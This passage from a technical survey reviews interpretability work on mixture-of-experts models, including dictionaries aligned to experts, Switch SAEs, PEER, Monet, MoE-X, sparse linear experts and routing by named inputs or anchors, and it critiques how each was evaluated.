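- **Random identity** has the same banks as NR-SAE but reassigns them to experts at random for every text sequence. This tests whether the banks need a stable link to particular experts.

After ten million tokens of training, NR-SAE explained the most variance in both versions.

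| Layout | Banks × features | Candidates per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Random identity | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The ranking is reliable for this setup. Bistras and Johnson trained each layout from three random starts, and the worst NR-SAE run beat the best run of every control.

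It is less clear how much the result shows about routing. In the transcoder version of the random control, all eight open banks receive the same input, with no information about which expert each should predict. The control's score of 0.118 was therefore bound to be low.

The wide control is also weaker than its size suggests. Each of its banks has 8,192 features for 128 experts, or 64 per expert, while NR-SAE has 512 per expert. An expert may rank first for one token and fifth for another, so the control has to learn similar features in several banks. Bistras and Johnson did not test a single dictionary of 65,536 features shared by all experts and ranks, which would avoid this repetition with the same number of parameters.

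The narrow control had one-sixteenth as many features as NR-SAE, and all 128 experts shared every bank, yet it reached a surprising 88 percent of NR-SAE's score in the SAE version. The outputs of different experts probably have a lot in common, at least in the directions that account for most of the variance.

### What the expert's identity reveals before training

Part of NR-SAE's advantage comes from the limited number of neurons in each expert. An expert in this model has 704 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the output. The expert's outputs therefore lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, while the stream has 2,816. If an expert had only one neuron, knowing that it ran would be enough to know the direction of its output, and only the amount would be left to find. NR-SAE gets a smaller benefit of the same kind because each bank only has to cover its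 own expert's subspace. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how much of the lead comes from this.

They propose using the expert's own neurons as a baseline, but have not run it. The baseline would keep only the four neurons that add the most to the expert's output, and would require no training. It differs from NR-SAE in that it chooses from 704 neurons instead of 512 features and allows negative activations. To replace the transcoder, it would have to run the expert whose output the transcoder is supposed to predict.

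Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. If four neurons explained as much variance as four trained features, the banks would add little. Each bank also has fewer features than its expert has neurons, whereas SAEs usually have many more features than dimensions, which lets them separate features in superposition. If an expert stores more than 512 features, its bank can't include them all.

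Bistras and Johnson report only one measure of quality, variance explained. They did not examine whether people can interpret the features, or whether changing a feature has a predictable effect on the model. They also did not run the model with reconstructed outputs, so nobody knows whether the errors of the eight experts cancel or build up when the layer adds them. NR-SAE leaves out the shared expert, which Shabalin and Piotrowski estimate can have as much influence as all the routed experts combined.

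The experiment covers one layer of one model, and ten million tokens gave only 611 training updates. The wide control in particular might improve with more training, but so far it isn't catching up. In the SAE version, NR-SAE's lead over it grew from 0.027 at two million tokens to 0.038 at ten million, and in the transcoder version the lead stayed between 0.08 and 0.09.

NR-SAE isn't faster yet either. It scores one-sixteenth as many candidates as the wide control, but took 10 to 16 percent more processor time to train.

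### Routers inside the dictionary

A dense model has no router for a dictionary to reuse, but researchers can build one into the dictionary to save computation. An ordinary SAE has to score every feature for every activation before discarding all but a few, and this scoring accounts for most of the computation in training very wide SAEs.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided an SAE into $N$ smaller SAEs, called experts, and trained a router to send each activation to just one of them:

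$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}\,E_{i^*}(x - b) + b,$$

where $i^*$ is the expert with the highest routing probability $p_{i^*}$, and $b$ is a learned constant. A load-balancing term like the one in MoE models keeps all the experts in use. With the total number of features fixed, each activation takes about $1/N$ of the computation.

Mudide and colleagues tested Switch SAEs mainly on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a dense model. Switch SAEs with two, four or eight experts of 24,576 features each reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs with 24,576 features in total, using the same computation per activation. They often reached the same error as ordinary SAEs with about a tenth of the training computation. When the researchers instead divided 24,576 features among 16 to 128 experts, the results were slightly worse than those of the best ordinary SAE.

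One cause is duplication. Only one expert handles each activation, so that expert must supply every feature used to reconstruct it. If one expert handles legal text and another handles recipes, and some of each is in French, both experts need a feature for French. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10 percent of features had a near-copy (another feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9), while ordinary SAEs had almost none.

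The penalty also depends on which activations the dictionary reconstructs. Mudide and colleagues measured it as a drop in the fraction of loss recovered, which is 1 if the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero. In layer 8, dividing a dictionary among eight experts lowered this fraction only from 0.994 to 0.993 on the residual stream, but from 0.868 to 0.801 on the output of the feed-forward network.

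In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce duplication by activating at least two experts per input. The active experts compete for a single quota of features, so each can supply some of them. They also used feature scaling, which amplifies the difference between each feature's input weights and the average for its expert. In the abstract, they report 24 percent lower reconstruction error and 99 percent less duplication than existing routed SAEs. In their main comparison, on GPT-2, the error was 37 to 43 percent lower than the next-best method's when 32 to 128 features were active. Activating a second expert produced most of the benefit.

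These gains may be partly due to weak baselines. To equalize computation, Xu and colleagues limited the ordinary SAEs to 768 features, one for each dimension of the activations, which leaves little room to separate features in superposition. Their Switch SAE had 32 experts of 768 features each but did no better than an ordinary SAE with 768 features. Mudide and colleagues tested the same configuration on the same layer earlier and found it only slightly worse than an ordinary SAE with 24,576 features. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to duplication, but a difference in training seems at least as likely.

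Each bank in NR-SAE describes one real expert, so finding the same feature in 40 banks would suggest that 40 experts write the same thing to the residual stream. Bistras and Johnson have not counted these duplicates, but a count would help measure how much the experts' outputs overlap in an MoE model.

### Replacing a dense layer with a mixture

Other work replaces the dense layer itself with one that uses routing. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) supports this approach by proving theorems which suggest that an MoE layer with far fewer active parameters can approximate a dense layer well if the dense layer's activations are sparse in some dictionary. It also confirms the approximation in trained models.

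Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed the mixture of decoders as an alternative to transcoders. A transcoder with 32 active features can only produce combinations of 32 fixed directions, although the output of a layer in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions. Their mixture keeps a full set of neurons $z$, all of them active, and makes the next step sparse:

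$$y = \sum_n a_n W_n z, \qquad W_n = \text{diag}(c_n)\,D.$$

The $W_n$ are the experts, and all but a few of the weights $a_n$ are zero. For GPT-2 the mixture has 21,490 experts, and storing a separate matrix for each would take about 51 billion parameters. Instead, all the experts share one matrix $D$, and expert $n$ has only a list $c_n$ of 768 numbers that rescale its output. The layer therefore simplifies to

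$$y = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot (D z).$$

For example, suppose $Dz$ is (2, 3). An expert with $c_1 = (1, 0.5)$ and weight 1 produces (2, 1.5) on its own. If a second expert with $c_2 = (-1, 2)$ and weight 0.5 is also active, the combined scaling is (0.5, 1.5) and the output is (1, 4.5). As long as $c_n$ contains no zeros, each expert can produce outputs in as many dimensions as $D$ can.

Oldfield and colleagues tested mixtures of experts and transcoders as replacements for layers in four dense models of up to 3 billion parameters. The mixture for Llama-3.2-3B had 86,015 experts and as many parameters as a transcoder with 98,304 features. At every level of sparsity tested, the models predicted text better with mixtures than with transcoders, and the mixtures' reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. On 34 probing tasks and in steering tests, the experts were about as good as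 transcoder features.

The mixtures are therefore more accurate than transcoders but not clearly easier to interpret. They may also explain less. A transcoder feature always writes the same direction, which a person can inspect, while an expert in the mixture rescales $Dz$, which comes from thousands of ordinary neurons that are all active at once. A label such as "sports news" describes when the rescaling happens, but $Dz$ itself is as hard to interpret as a dense layer. One expert also tended to become active on every token, much like the shared expert in an MoE model, although it wasn't designed to.

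*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a related method without these shared neurons. Each unit has its own small matrix, which acts directly on the layer's input whenever the unit is active. The researchers wanted to avoid a weakness of transcoders, which represented addition as a lookup table, with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". A single transform could in principle cover many such cases.

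On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest mixtures had a better trade-off between error and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In another model, the mixtures also responded to small input changes more like the original layer, which matters for tracing causes.

People could usually tell when a transform was active, for example on Spanish text, but had more trouble working out what it did. When Lindsey and colleagues listed the pairs of input and output features that a transform connected most strongly, the lists were hard to interpret. They had more success following transforms through attribution graphs for particular prompts. Even then, some transforms were uninformative, such as a "France" transform that linked a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

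## Models with many small or sparse experts, built to be readable

Researchers train dictionaries because a model's own parts don't correspond to single concepts. A more ambitious approach is to build a model whose parts do. An ordinary MoE layer has too few experts for each to handle a single concept. With hundreds of thousands of experts, each might handle only one, and the router's choices would show which concepts are present in a token. Such a model would need no dictionary and so would avoid reconstruction errors. Herbst and colleagues reported a trend toward clearer neurons in models with sparser routing, which gives some encouragement.

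### Finding a few experts among a million

The technique for handling so many experts came from research on efficiency. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, introduced PEER, a layer with 1,048,576 experts. Each expert is a single neuron,

$$e_i(x) = \sigma(u_i^{\top}x)\,v_i,$$

which reads one direction $u_i$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ and writes one direction $v_i$. Eight routing heads share the pool and select 16 experts each, so 128 neurons run per token.

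An ordinary router would have to compare every token with a million keys. PEER instead arranges the experts in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The router scores the rows with one half of its query vector and the columns with the other half. An expert's score is the sum of its row and column scores, so the best 16 experts must lie in the best 16 rows and the best 16 columns. That leaves 256 candidates, and the search takes about as much computation as 1,300 comparisons.

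With equal training compute, a model with one PEER layer in the middle reached a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, compared with 17.12 for a model with an ordinary MoE layer of 128 experts and 18.31 for a dense model. The paper doesn't examine whether people can interpret the experts.

The most obvious drawback is storage. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, a million such experts have 4.3 billion parameters per layer. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) calculates that using them throughout a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters.

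Speed is another problem, because the selected neurons are scattered across memory and processors spend much of their time fetching them. In *OmniMoE*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) reduced the delay from 73 milliseconds with PEER to 6.7 with their own layer of tiny experts, partly by grouping tokens that need the same experts. According to *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025), splitting a model into very small experts also requires much larger routers and more communication between processors.

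Training also gets harder, because with 128 of 1,048,576 experts active per token, each expert is trained on an average of one token in 8,192. Load balancing also conflicts with the goal of one concept per expert, because some concepts are much more common than others. Commas appear far more often than mentions of cartilage, so a single expert for commas would process far more tokens than a single expert for cartilage.

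### Building experts from two halves

Park and colleagues' model, Monet, reduces storage by assembling experts from interchangeable halves. In the simpler of its two versions, a bottom half $U_i$ turns the token's vector into a few neurons, and a top half $V_j$ turns those neurons into an output:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,$$

where $b_i$ and $c_j$ are learned constants. Any bottom half can work with any top half. Four of each make 16 experts from eight stored halves, and eight of each make 64 experts from 16. Twice the storage gives four times as many experts, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of the expert count.

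Monet has 512 halves of each kind per layer, which pair up to form 262,144 experts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each half has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, so all 1,024 halves have 33.6 million. Storing every expert separately would take 17.2 billion weights.

The saving means the experts are far from independent. Each half belongs to 512 experts, and all the experts are built from the same 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, a normal number for a dense layer in a model of this width.

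Their routing scores are linked as well. Suppose a routing head gives bottom halves 1 and 2 weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and top halves A and B weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Expert 1A then gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, 1B gets 0.28, 2A gets 0.18 and 2B gets 0.12. The head can't select 1A and 2B without also selecting 1B and 2A. Monet's layers have several heads (eight in this model), which loosens the restriction.

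Monet doesn't save computation either. Grouping tokens by expert is impractical with so many experts, so the layer computes all the halves for every token and multiplies most of the results by zero, and in that sense it isn't conditional computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 percent more computation than a comparable dense model with the LLaMA architecture. It would need 29 percent more if each layer had its own routing, but Monet reuses routing scores for four layers at a time.

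### Removing knowledge by switching off experts

Park and colleagues show that some experts have recognizable themes, such as US states or chemical formulas. One expert is active on "Bay" in place names and another on "Bay" in "Bayesian". But these are selected examples, and nobody has counted how many of the 262,144 experts are this clear. A chat version of Monet also generated descriptions of its own experts, some of them vague. For example, it described the theme of a cartilage expert as a "thin, flexible, and protective membrane" around living tissues, which would fit many other things. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated these descriptions quantitatively.

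Their stronger evidence comes from switching experts off. They first assigned an expert to one of 14 subjects if its routing probability was at least twice as high in that subject as in any other. They then switched off all the experts for one subject and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers all 14.

Accuracy on the targeted subject fell by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.2 points on the other subjects. Chemistry fell the most, by 5.5 points, while law fell by only 0.8. These effects are small partly because the model had little knowledge to lose, scoring about 35 percent on questions where guessing gives 25. The engineering set has only 145 questions, so its drop of 4.1 points amounts to six questions.

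The same procedure did more collateral damage in three other models, but those comparisons are not well matched:

- In the dense LLaMA model, it removed an average of 6 percent of the neurons per subject, compared with 2.2 percent of the experts in Monet.
- No expert in OLMoE met the criterion, so the researchers removed the expert that was most active on each subject. If OLMoE has a "standing committee" of experts that are busy on everything, this would often have removed one of its members.
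- Gemma 2 ran with SAE reconstructions in place of its own activations. Its accuracy on a given subject fell by nearly the same amount whichever subject's features the researchers suppressed, so most of the loss probably came from reconstruction errors.

The results for programming languages are more convincing. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. Removing the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 percentage points for Python and by an average of about 1 point for five other languages. Removing another language's experts lowered the share for that language by between 9.1 points (JavaScript) and 26.6 points (PHP).

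In the published examples, after its Python experts were removed, the model continued one Python function with a shell script and another with C-style code. The experts may therefore control which language the model writes more than whether it can solve the problem.

Removing experts whose routing scores correlated with toxic text also reduced toxic output. An automated classifier judged 25 continuations of each prompt in a difficult set. The full model produced at least one toxic continuation for 93 percent of the prompts. Removing 4.1 percent of the experts lowered that share to 77 percent and didn't change the model's average score on general benchmarks. Removing 14.4 percent lowered the share to 56 percent and the benchmark average by about one point.

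Switching off expert 1A sets one product of routing scores to zero and leaves both halves of the expert in place for the other experts that use them. Park and colleagues call this unlearning, but it deletes nothing, so anyone with the model's weights could switch the expert back on.

Building models this way lowers general performance modestly. On eight benchmarks, the better version of Monet, which splits experts into left and right halves, averaged 0.6 to 1.0 points below slightly smaller LLaMA models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 0.7 to 1.7 points, widest for the largest model. By comparison, Gemma 2's average fell by about 10 points when SAE reconstructions replaced the outputs of its feed-forward layers.

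### Few experts with few active neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts at eight and tried to make the neurons inside them readable. Their model, MoE-X, relies on a way of rewriting an MoE layer. If $z^{(j)}$ holds the neurons of expert $j$, $\omega_j$ is its routing weight and $W^{(j)}$ its output matrix, then

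$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j W^{(j)} z^{(j)} = \big[\,W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(M)}\,\big] \begin{bmatrix} \omega_1 z^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \omega_M z^{(M)} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side is one wide feed-forward layer containing every expert's neurons, with zeros for the experts that don't run. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two experts active, the layer has 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are nonzero.

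MoE-X further reduces the number of active neurons by using ReLU inside the experts. ReLU turns negative inputs into zeros, while GELU, a common and smoother alternative, turns most of them into small nonzero values. About 166 neurons were active per token with ReLU, compared with about 4,091 with GELU.

The router helps by favoring the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert to find out would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the weights:

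1. For each entry $i$ of the token's vector, take the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the weights that connect it to the expert's neurons.
2. Treat these weights as random draws from a normal distribution. A neuron's input before ReLU then has mean $\mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i$ and variance $\sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$.
3. The expected number of active neurons is $D\,\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$, where $D$ is the number of neurons in the expert and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
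4. Select the experts for which this number is lowest.

An expert with 2,048 neurons should have about 325 active neurons if $\mu_h/\sigma_h = -1$ and about 137 if the ratio is −1.5, so the router would favor an expert with the lower ratio. In tests, the routing scores correlated with the actual number of active neurons more strongly than −0.95.

This rule would give the highest score to an expert with no active neurons, even though that expert would contribute nothing. Only the rest of the training objective pushes the experts to be useful when the router selects them.

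### Chess as an answer key

Unlike the concepts in ordinary text, the facts of a chess position are fully known. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in records of chess games, then compared neurons in the sixth layer with 768 facts about the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Coverage measures whether each fact has a matching neuron:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g),$$

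where $G$ is the set of facts and $\phi_{i,t}$ predicts that a fact holds whenever neuron $i$ exceeds threshold $t$. Reconstruction uses only neurons that are right at least 95 percent of the time when they indicate a fact. It measures how well these neurons together recover the whole board.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
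| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE, 8 experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X has the best scores, and it predicted moves about as well as the others. But its coverage is barely higher than an ordinary MoE model's, so its special design improved only reconstruction. Nearly all of that gain came from ReLU, which raised the reconstruction score to 0.829 with a normal router. ReLU did not help the dense model, and the paper doesn't explain why.

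The starting weights mattered just as much. MoE-X reached 0.840 only when it began with the weights of a trained dense model. Trained from scratch, it did slightly worse on reconstruction than a dense model trained for the same total time. Yang and colleagues say this is because each expert in a new MoE model is trained on only a fraction of the data.

As with sparse probing, taking the best match for each fact favors models with more neurons. The MoE-X layer has 16,384 neurons to choose from, while the dense layer has 4,096. In a preliminary experiment by the same researchers, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. The two experiments must have differed in other ways too, but the result fits the earlier evidence that more neurons account for much of the MoE advantage.

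### Why Monet does badly on chess

In this test, the two designs with the most experts are less readable than an ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the shared row and column keys prevent experts from acting independently.

The disagreement with Park and colleagues may be partly about what to measure. Yang and colleagues scored neurons multiplied by their routing weights, whereas Park and colleagues make claims about experts. Each expert in Monet is a pair of halves, and a neuron in a bottom half belongs to 512 experts. It would be fairer to score the 262,144 products of routing weights, one for each expert, against the same facts about the board. This explanation doesn't apply to PEER, where each expert is a single neuron.

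### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text in two sizes, with 180 and 555 million active parameters. On one test set, both had lower (better) perplexity than dense GPT-2 models, at 19.42 versus 22.83 for the smaller size and 14.78 versus 17.19 for the larger. The dense models had only 124 and 354 million parameters, so they used less computation per token. Ordinary MoE models the same size as MoE-X performed about as well.

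To measure readability, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from examples, then judge from the description which of 200 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the passages did. The smaller MoE-X matched SAE features from the smaller GPT-2, and the larger MoE-X beat them. Comparing the larger MoE-X with an SAE for the larger GPT-2 would have been more informative. Yang and colleagues also didn't remove or change any neurons to find out what they do.

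### One-neuron experts without a nonlinearity

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, returned to PEER's single-neuron experts and removed the nonlinear function $\sigma$. The resulting layer, called sgatlin, computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}}\,\big(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot x\big).$$

It has 16 parallel channels, each with its own neurons, and selects eight from each channel. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has 92,416 neurons per layer and runs 128 of them, or 0.14 percent.

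Once the router has chosen the neurons and their weights, the layer only multiplies $x$ by a matrix. This appeals to interpretability researchers because they can analyze a matrix with ordinary linear algebra. The layer as a whole is still nonlinear because the selection changes with the input and each weight $g_i$ is a linear function of $x$, so every active neuron multiplies two linear functions of $x$ together.

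Putting a nonlinearity back made the model much worse, raising test perplexity from 18.19 to 20.64 with Swish, 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU. Schug concludes that the selection alone makes the layer nonlinear enough. A nonlinearity probably also hurts because it wastes neurons when only 128 are running in a layer. For example, a neuron with a weight of 0.5 and a reading of −2 adds −1 times its output direction, but ReLU would set that contribution to zero. MoE-X needs ReLU because its router selects blocks of 2,048 neurons, whereas sgatlin's router already selects neurons one at a time.

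Schug compared sgatlin with two kinds of dense layer, with an ordinary MoE layer and with PEER, at four training budgets and in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Across the four budgets, sgatlin improved perplexity. But the MoE baseline had two of its 16 experts active, which makes it much less sparse than current models. Schug also notes that equal numbers of operations don't mean equal training time, since current hardware is better suited to dense computation.

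The interpretability study used a much smaller, four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The selected neurons and their weights determine which matrix processes a token, so Schug looked for tokens with similar selections. For one use of "dog", the closest matches were other uses of "dog", followed by words such as "bunny" and "kitten". Matches for the name "Max" were mostly other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection to the word.

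As with expert paths, tokens may have similar selections only because their vectors are similar. Schug didn't check whether matching tokens by their full vectors would give equally sensible neighbors.

An intervention went further. Schug took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", which the training stories often continue with "slow", and replaced the selections and weights in one run with those from the other. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers, the effect is

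$$\text{NIE} = \frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{other prompt}} - m_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the difference is 4 for the original prompt, −4 for the other prompt, and 2 after the swap, the effect is (2 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 0.25. A value of 1 would mean the selections account for the whole difference between the prompts. Schug describes the effects as moderate. They were larger when the swap was at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes "turtle".

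Schug's measurements also give some support to Yang and colleagues' criticism of shared keys. The sgatlin router uses the same grid method as PEER, and neurons that share a key ran together more often than others. If two neurons usually run together, a concept could be spread across both, and looking at each one separately would miss it.

### Evidence and scale

| Design | Largest model | Descriptions and matching | Interventions |
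|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | Selected examples; the model's own descriptions | Removing experts by subject, programming language and toxicity |
| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | Known chess positions; automated descriptions of 1,000 neurons | None |
| sgatlin | 4 billion parameters for perplexity, four small layers for interpretability | Tokens with similar selections | Swapping selections between prompts |

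Monet has the best causal evidence, but only for large groups of experts. Each test removed the experts for one subject, between 11,000 and 118,000 of them across the model's six routing groups. The results support the claim that Monet separates broad subjects, but not that each expert represents a single concept, as its full name, "mixture of monosemantic experts", implies. Only MoE-X has an interpretability score for randomly chosen units on ordinary text, and a language model did the scoring. No study has removed single experts or neurons and checked whether the effects match their descriptions.

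None of these designs has been tried at close to the scale of leading models. The K2 Team's largest model has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest Monet. Shi and colleagues point out that large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use a few hundred large experts because these suit the hardware.

Experts might be harder to read in larger models, since larger models store more concepts. Zhuo and colleagues' dictionary for one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B had roughly a million features, about four times the number of experts in a Monet layer. If a layer of that model really represents so many concepts, experts in a Monet model of the same size would have to represent more than one concept each.

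Developers are more likely to adopt a readable design if it also makes models cheaper or better. Monet needs more computation and performs slightly worse, so its adoption depends on developers who value interpretability for its own sake. Single-neuron experts have a better chance of being adopted because they improve perplexity for the same amount of computation, and Shi and colleagues have made them much faster to run in models with up to 1.7 billion active parameters. But Shi and colleagues' layer also includes an ordinary dense network that runs on every token and handles general knowledge, and that network would be as hard to read as any other dense layer.

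## Routing by named inputs, fixed anchors or separate outputs

Monet and MoE-X are designed to make experts, or the neurons inside them, interpretable. Other designs instead restrict which inputs an expert receives, how the router chooses it or which outputs it can affect, so that people know part of the network's structure before training begins. Most networks built this way are small.

### Decision trees with networks inside

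A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of smaller decisions. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) explains that a person can check or dispute each step separately, for example when a tree distinguishes a burger from waffle fries. But trees lagged behind neural networks in accuracy by up to 40 percent on image classification, and earlier hybrids of the two fell short even on images of 32 by 32 pixels. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note that a single well-optimized tree can match complex models in some settings, mainly noisy ones.

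A neural tree keeps the branches but learns them by gradient descent. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the output of a branching node $n$ as

$$h_n(x) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{child}(n)} g_c(x)\,h_c(x),$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the probability of sending input $x$ to child $c$, and $h_c(x)$ is that child's output. This is the weighted sum of an MoE layer, repeated at every branching point. Suppose the root sends an image left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If the left leaf gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the right leaf gives it 0.3, the tree's answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

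Some neural trees switch to hard routing after training and follow only the most likely branch, which gives 0.9 in this example. A reader can then follow one path from the root to the answer. With soft routing, every leaf contributes to the answer, so the most likely path is only part of the explanation. A tree with ten levels of two-way branches has 1,024 leaves.

The forum proposal *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* considers two ways to apply trees to large models, one of which is to add a tree after training. *NBDT* (Wan, 2021) replaced a network's final linear layer with a sequence of decisions and matched or beat modern networks on standard image benchmarks. The earlier layers stay the same, so a reader might learn that the model settled on "animal" before "dog", but not how it recognized an animal. The hybrid proposed in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural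 networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán) has the same limit. Its tree uses only a few features at each split, but those features still come from convolutional layers.

The more ambitious option in *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* is to arrange the whole network as a tree. Each branch would receive its own segment of the data, which people could summarize with a word cloud. If a branch learned something unwanted, they could remove it or retrain it on only the text that had reached it. But each level of a two-way tree has twice as many sub-networks as the one above, so 20 levels would end in about a million. To compensate, the proposal would make the sub-networks smaller at lower levels, since each handles a simpler set of data. It outlines an experiment that would copy the layers of a small GPT-2 into a tree with random splits and then train the splits, but reports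 no results.

Even in such a tree, a word cloud shows what goes down a branch, but not what the network there does with it. Some recent designs also make the branches harder to follow. Ji and colleagues describe trees that use attention to transform the input as it passes from node to node. This makes the tree more capable, but a lower node makes its decision on a vector that earlier branches have altered, so people can't read that decision as a question about the original input.

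### Experts that see only named inputs

In an ordinary MoE layer, every selected expert receives the token's whole vector. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, instead give each expert only a group of input features that people have defined and named. One of their tasks is to predict early in an online course whether a student will pass, using 45 features of the student's clicks. The groups have names such as effort, regularity and proactivity, and the effort expert sees only the effort features. The prediction is

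$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} G(x)_i\, f_i\big(x_{(i)}\big),$$

where $x_{(i)}$ contains the features in group $i$, $f_i$ is that group's expert, and $G(x)_i$ is its weight. The weights come from a gate:

1. A small network reads the whole input and scores each group.
2. A method called Gumbel-softmax turns each score into a value that behaves almost like an on-off switch but still lets gradients through.
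3. If the value is above a threshold, the group's expert contributes. Otherwise its weight is zero.

During training, all the weights stay above zero so that every expert learns. The threshold takes full effect only when the trained model makes predictions. The gate chooses once for each input, not in every layer, so there is only one choice to explain. A simpler version, feature gating, selects individual features and passes them all to a single network.

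Swamy and colleagues say that the design supports explanations of the form "because and only because" the input fell into certain named categories. This is true of the experts, which can't use features outside their groups, but not quite true of the whole model, because the gate uses all the features. Suppose a student studies irregularly, and the gate therefore switches off the regularity group and gives all the weight to effort. The explanation would include only effort. But if the student had studied more regularly, the gate might have selected both groups and the prediction might have changed. A full explanation would also need to show why the gate chose the groups it did.

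The experts are also ordinary neural networks, so the explanation doesn't show how the effort expert turned a student's clicks into a prediction. Swamy and colleagues accept this because they aim to tell users which features the model used.

The restriction did not reduce accuracy much on these tasks. Averaged over four courses, balanced accuracy was 76.7 percent for an unrestricted network, 77.6 percent with groups from learning science, 78.1 percent with groups that GPT-4 proposed, and 75.6 percent with groups based on ten earlier papers. Results on news and sentiment classification were within a point of the unrestricted models. On a breast cancer dataset, group routing scored 94.9 percent, compared with 89.7 for the unrestricted model and 78.2 for feature gating. The test set was a tenth of the dataset's 569 patients, so a difference of five points amounts to about three patients.

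How informative an expert's name is depends on the rule that assigns inputs to it. For text, Swamy and colleagues assigned words to ten experts using the subject categories that libraries use for books. The "language" expert ran far more often than the others on news articles, and the researchers suspect that it collected words with no close match in any category. In one example, the model correctly classified a business article using mainly its technology and arts experts.

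Swamy and colleagues also asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of predictions for four students. On a scale of 1 to 5, with the criteria weighted by importance, feature gating averaged 3.78. Group routing, the mixture-of-experts version, averaged 3.41, hardly better than the 3.38 and 3.20 of two earlier interpretable designs. The better of those two also scored highest for completeness. The researchers had to rework the earlier designs' explanations for a non-technical audience, which may have affected the ratings. The study measured teachers' preferences and did not test whether the explanations helped them predict the model's behavior.

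This approach would be hard to apply to the layers of a language model, because attention mixes information between words. An expert that received only the "science" words would still receive information from the rest of the text.

### Routing by similarity to an anchor

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, leave the experts' inputs alone and change the score. They first posted this work in September 2025. Each expert has an anchor, a vector that the model learns in training and that stays fixed afterwards. The router compares the anchor $a_i$ with the token's vector $h$:

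$$r_i = \tau\,\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\|h\|\,\|a_i\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The learned number $\tau$, about 10, determines how strongly the router favors the closest anchors.

An ordinary router computes only the numerator. For the token $h = (1, 1)$ and two experts with vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1), the ordinary scores are 3 and 2, so an ordinary router picks the first expert because its vector is longer. The cosines are 0.71 and 1, so a cosine router picks the second expert, whose vector points in the same direction as the token. With $\tau = 10$, the second expert gets 95 percent of the weight.

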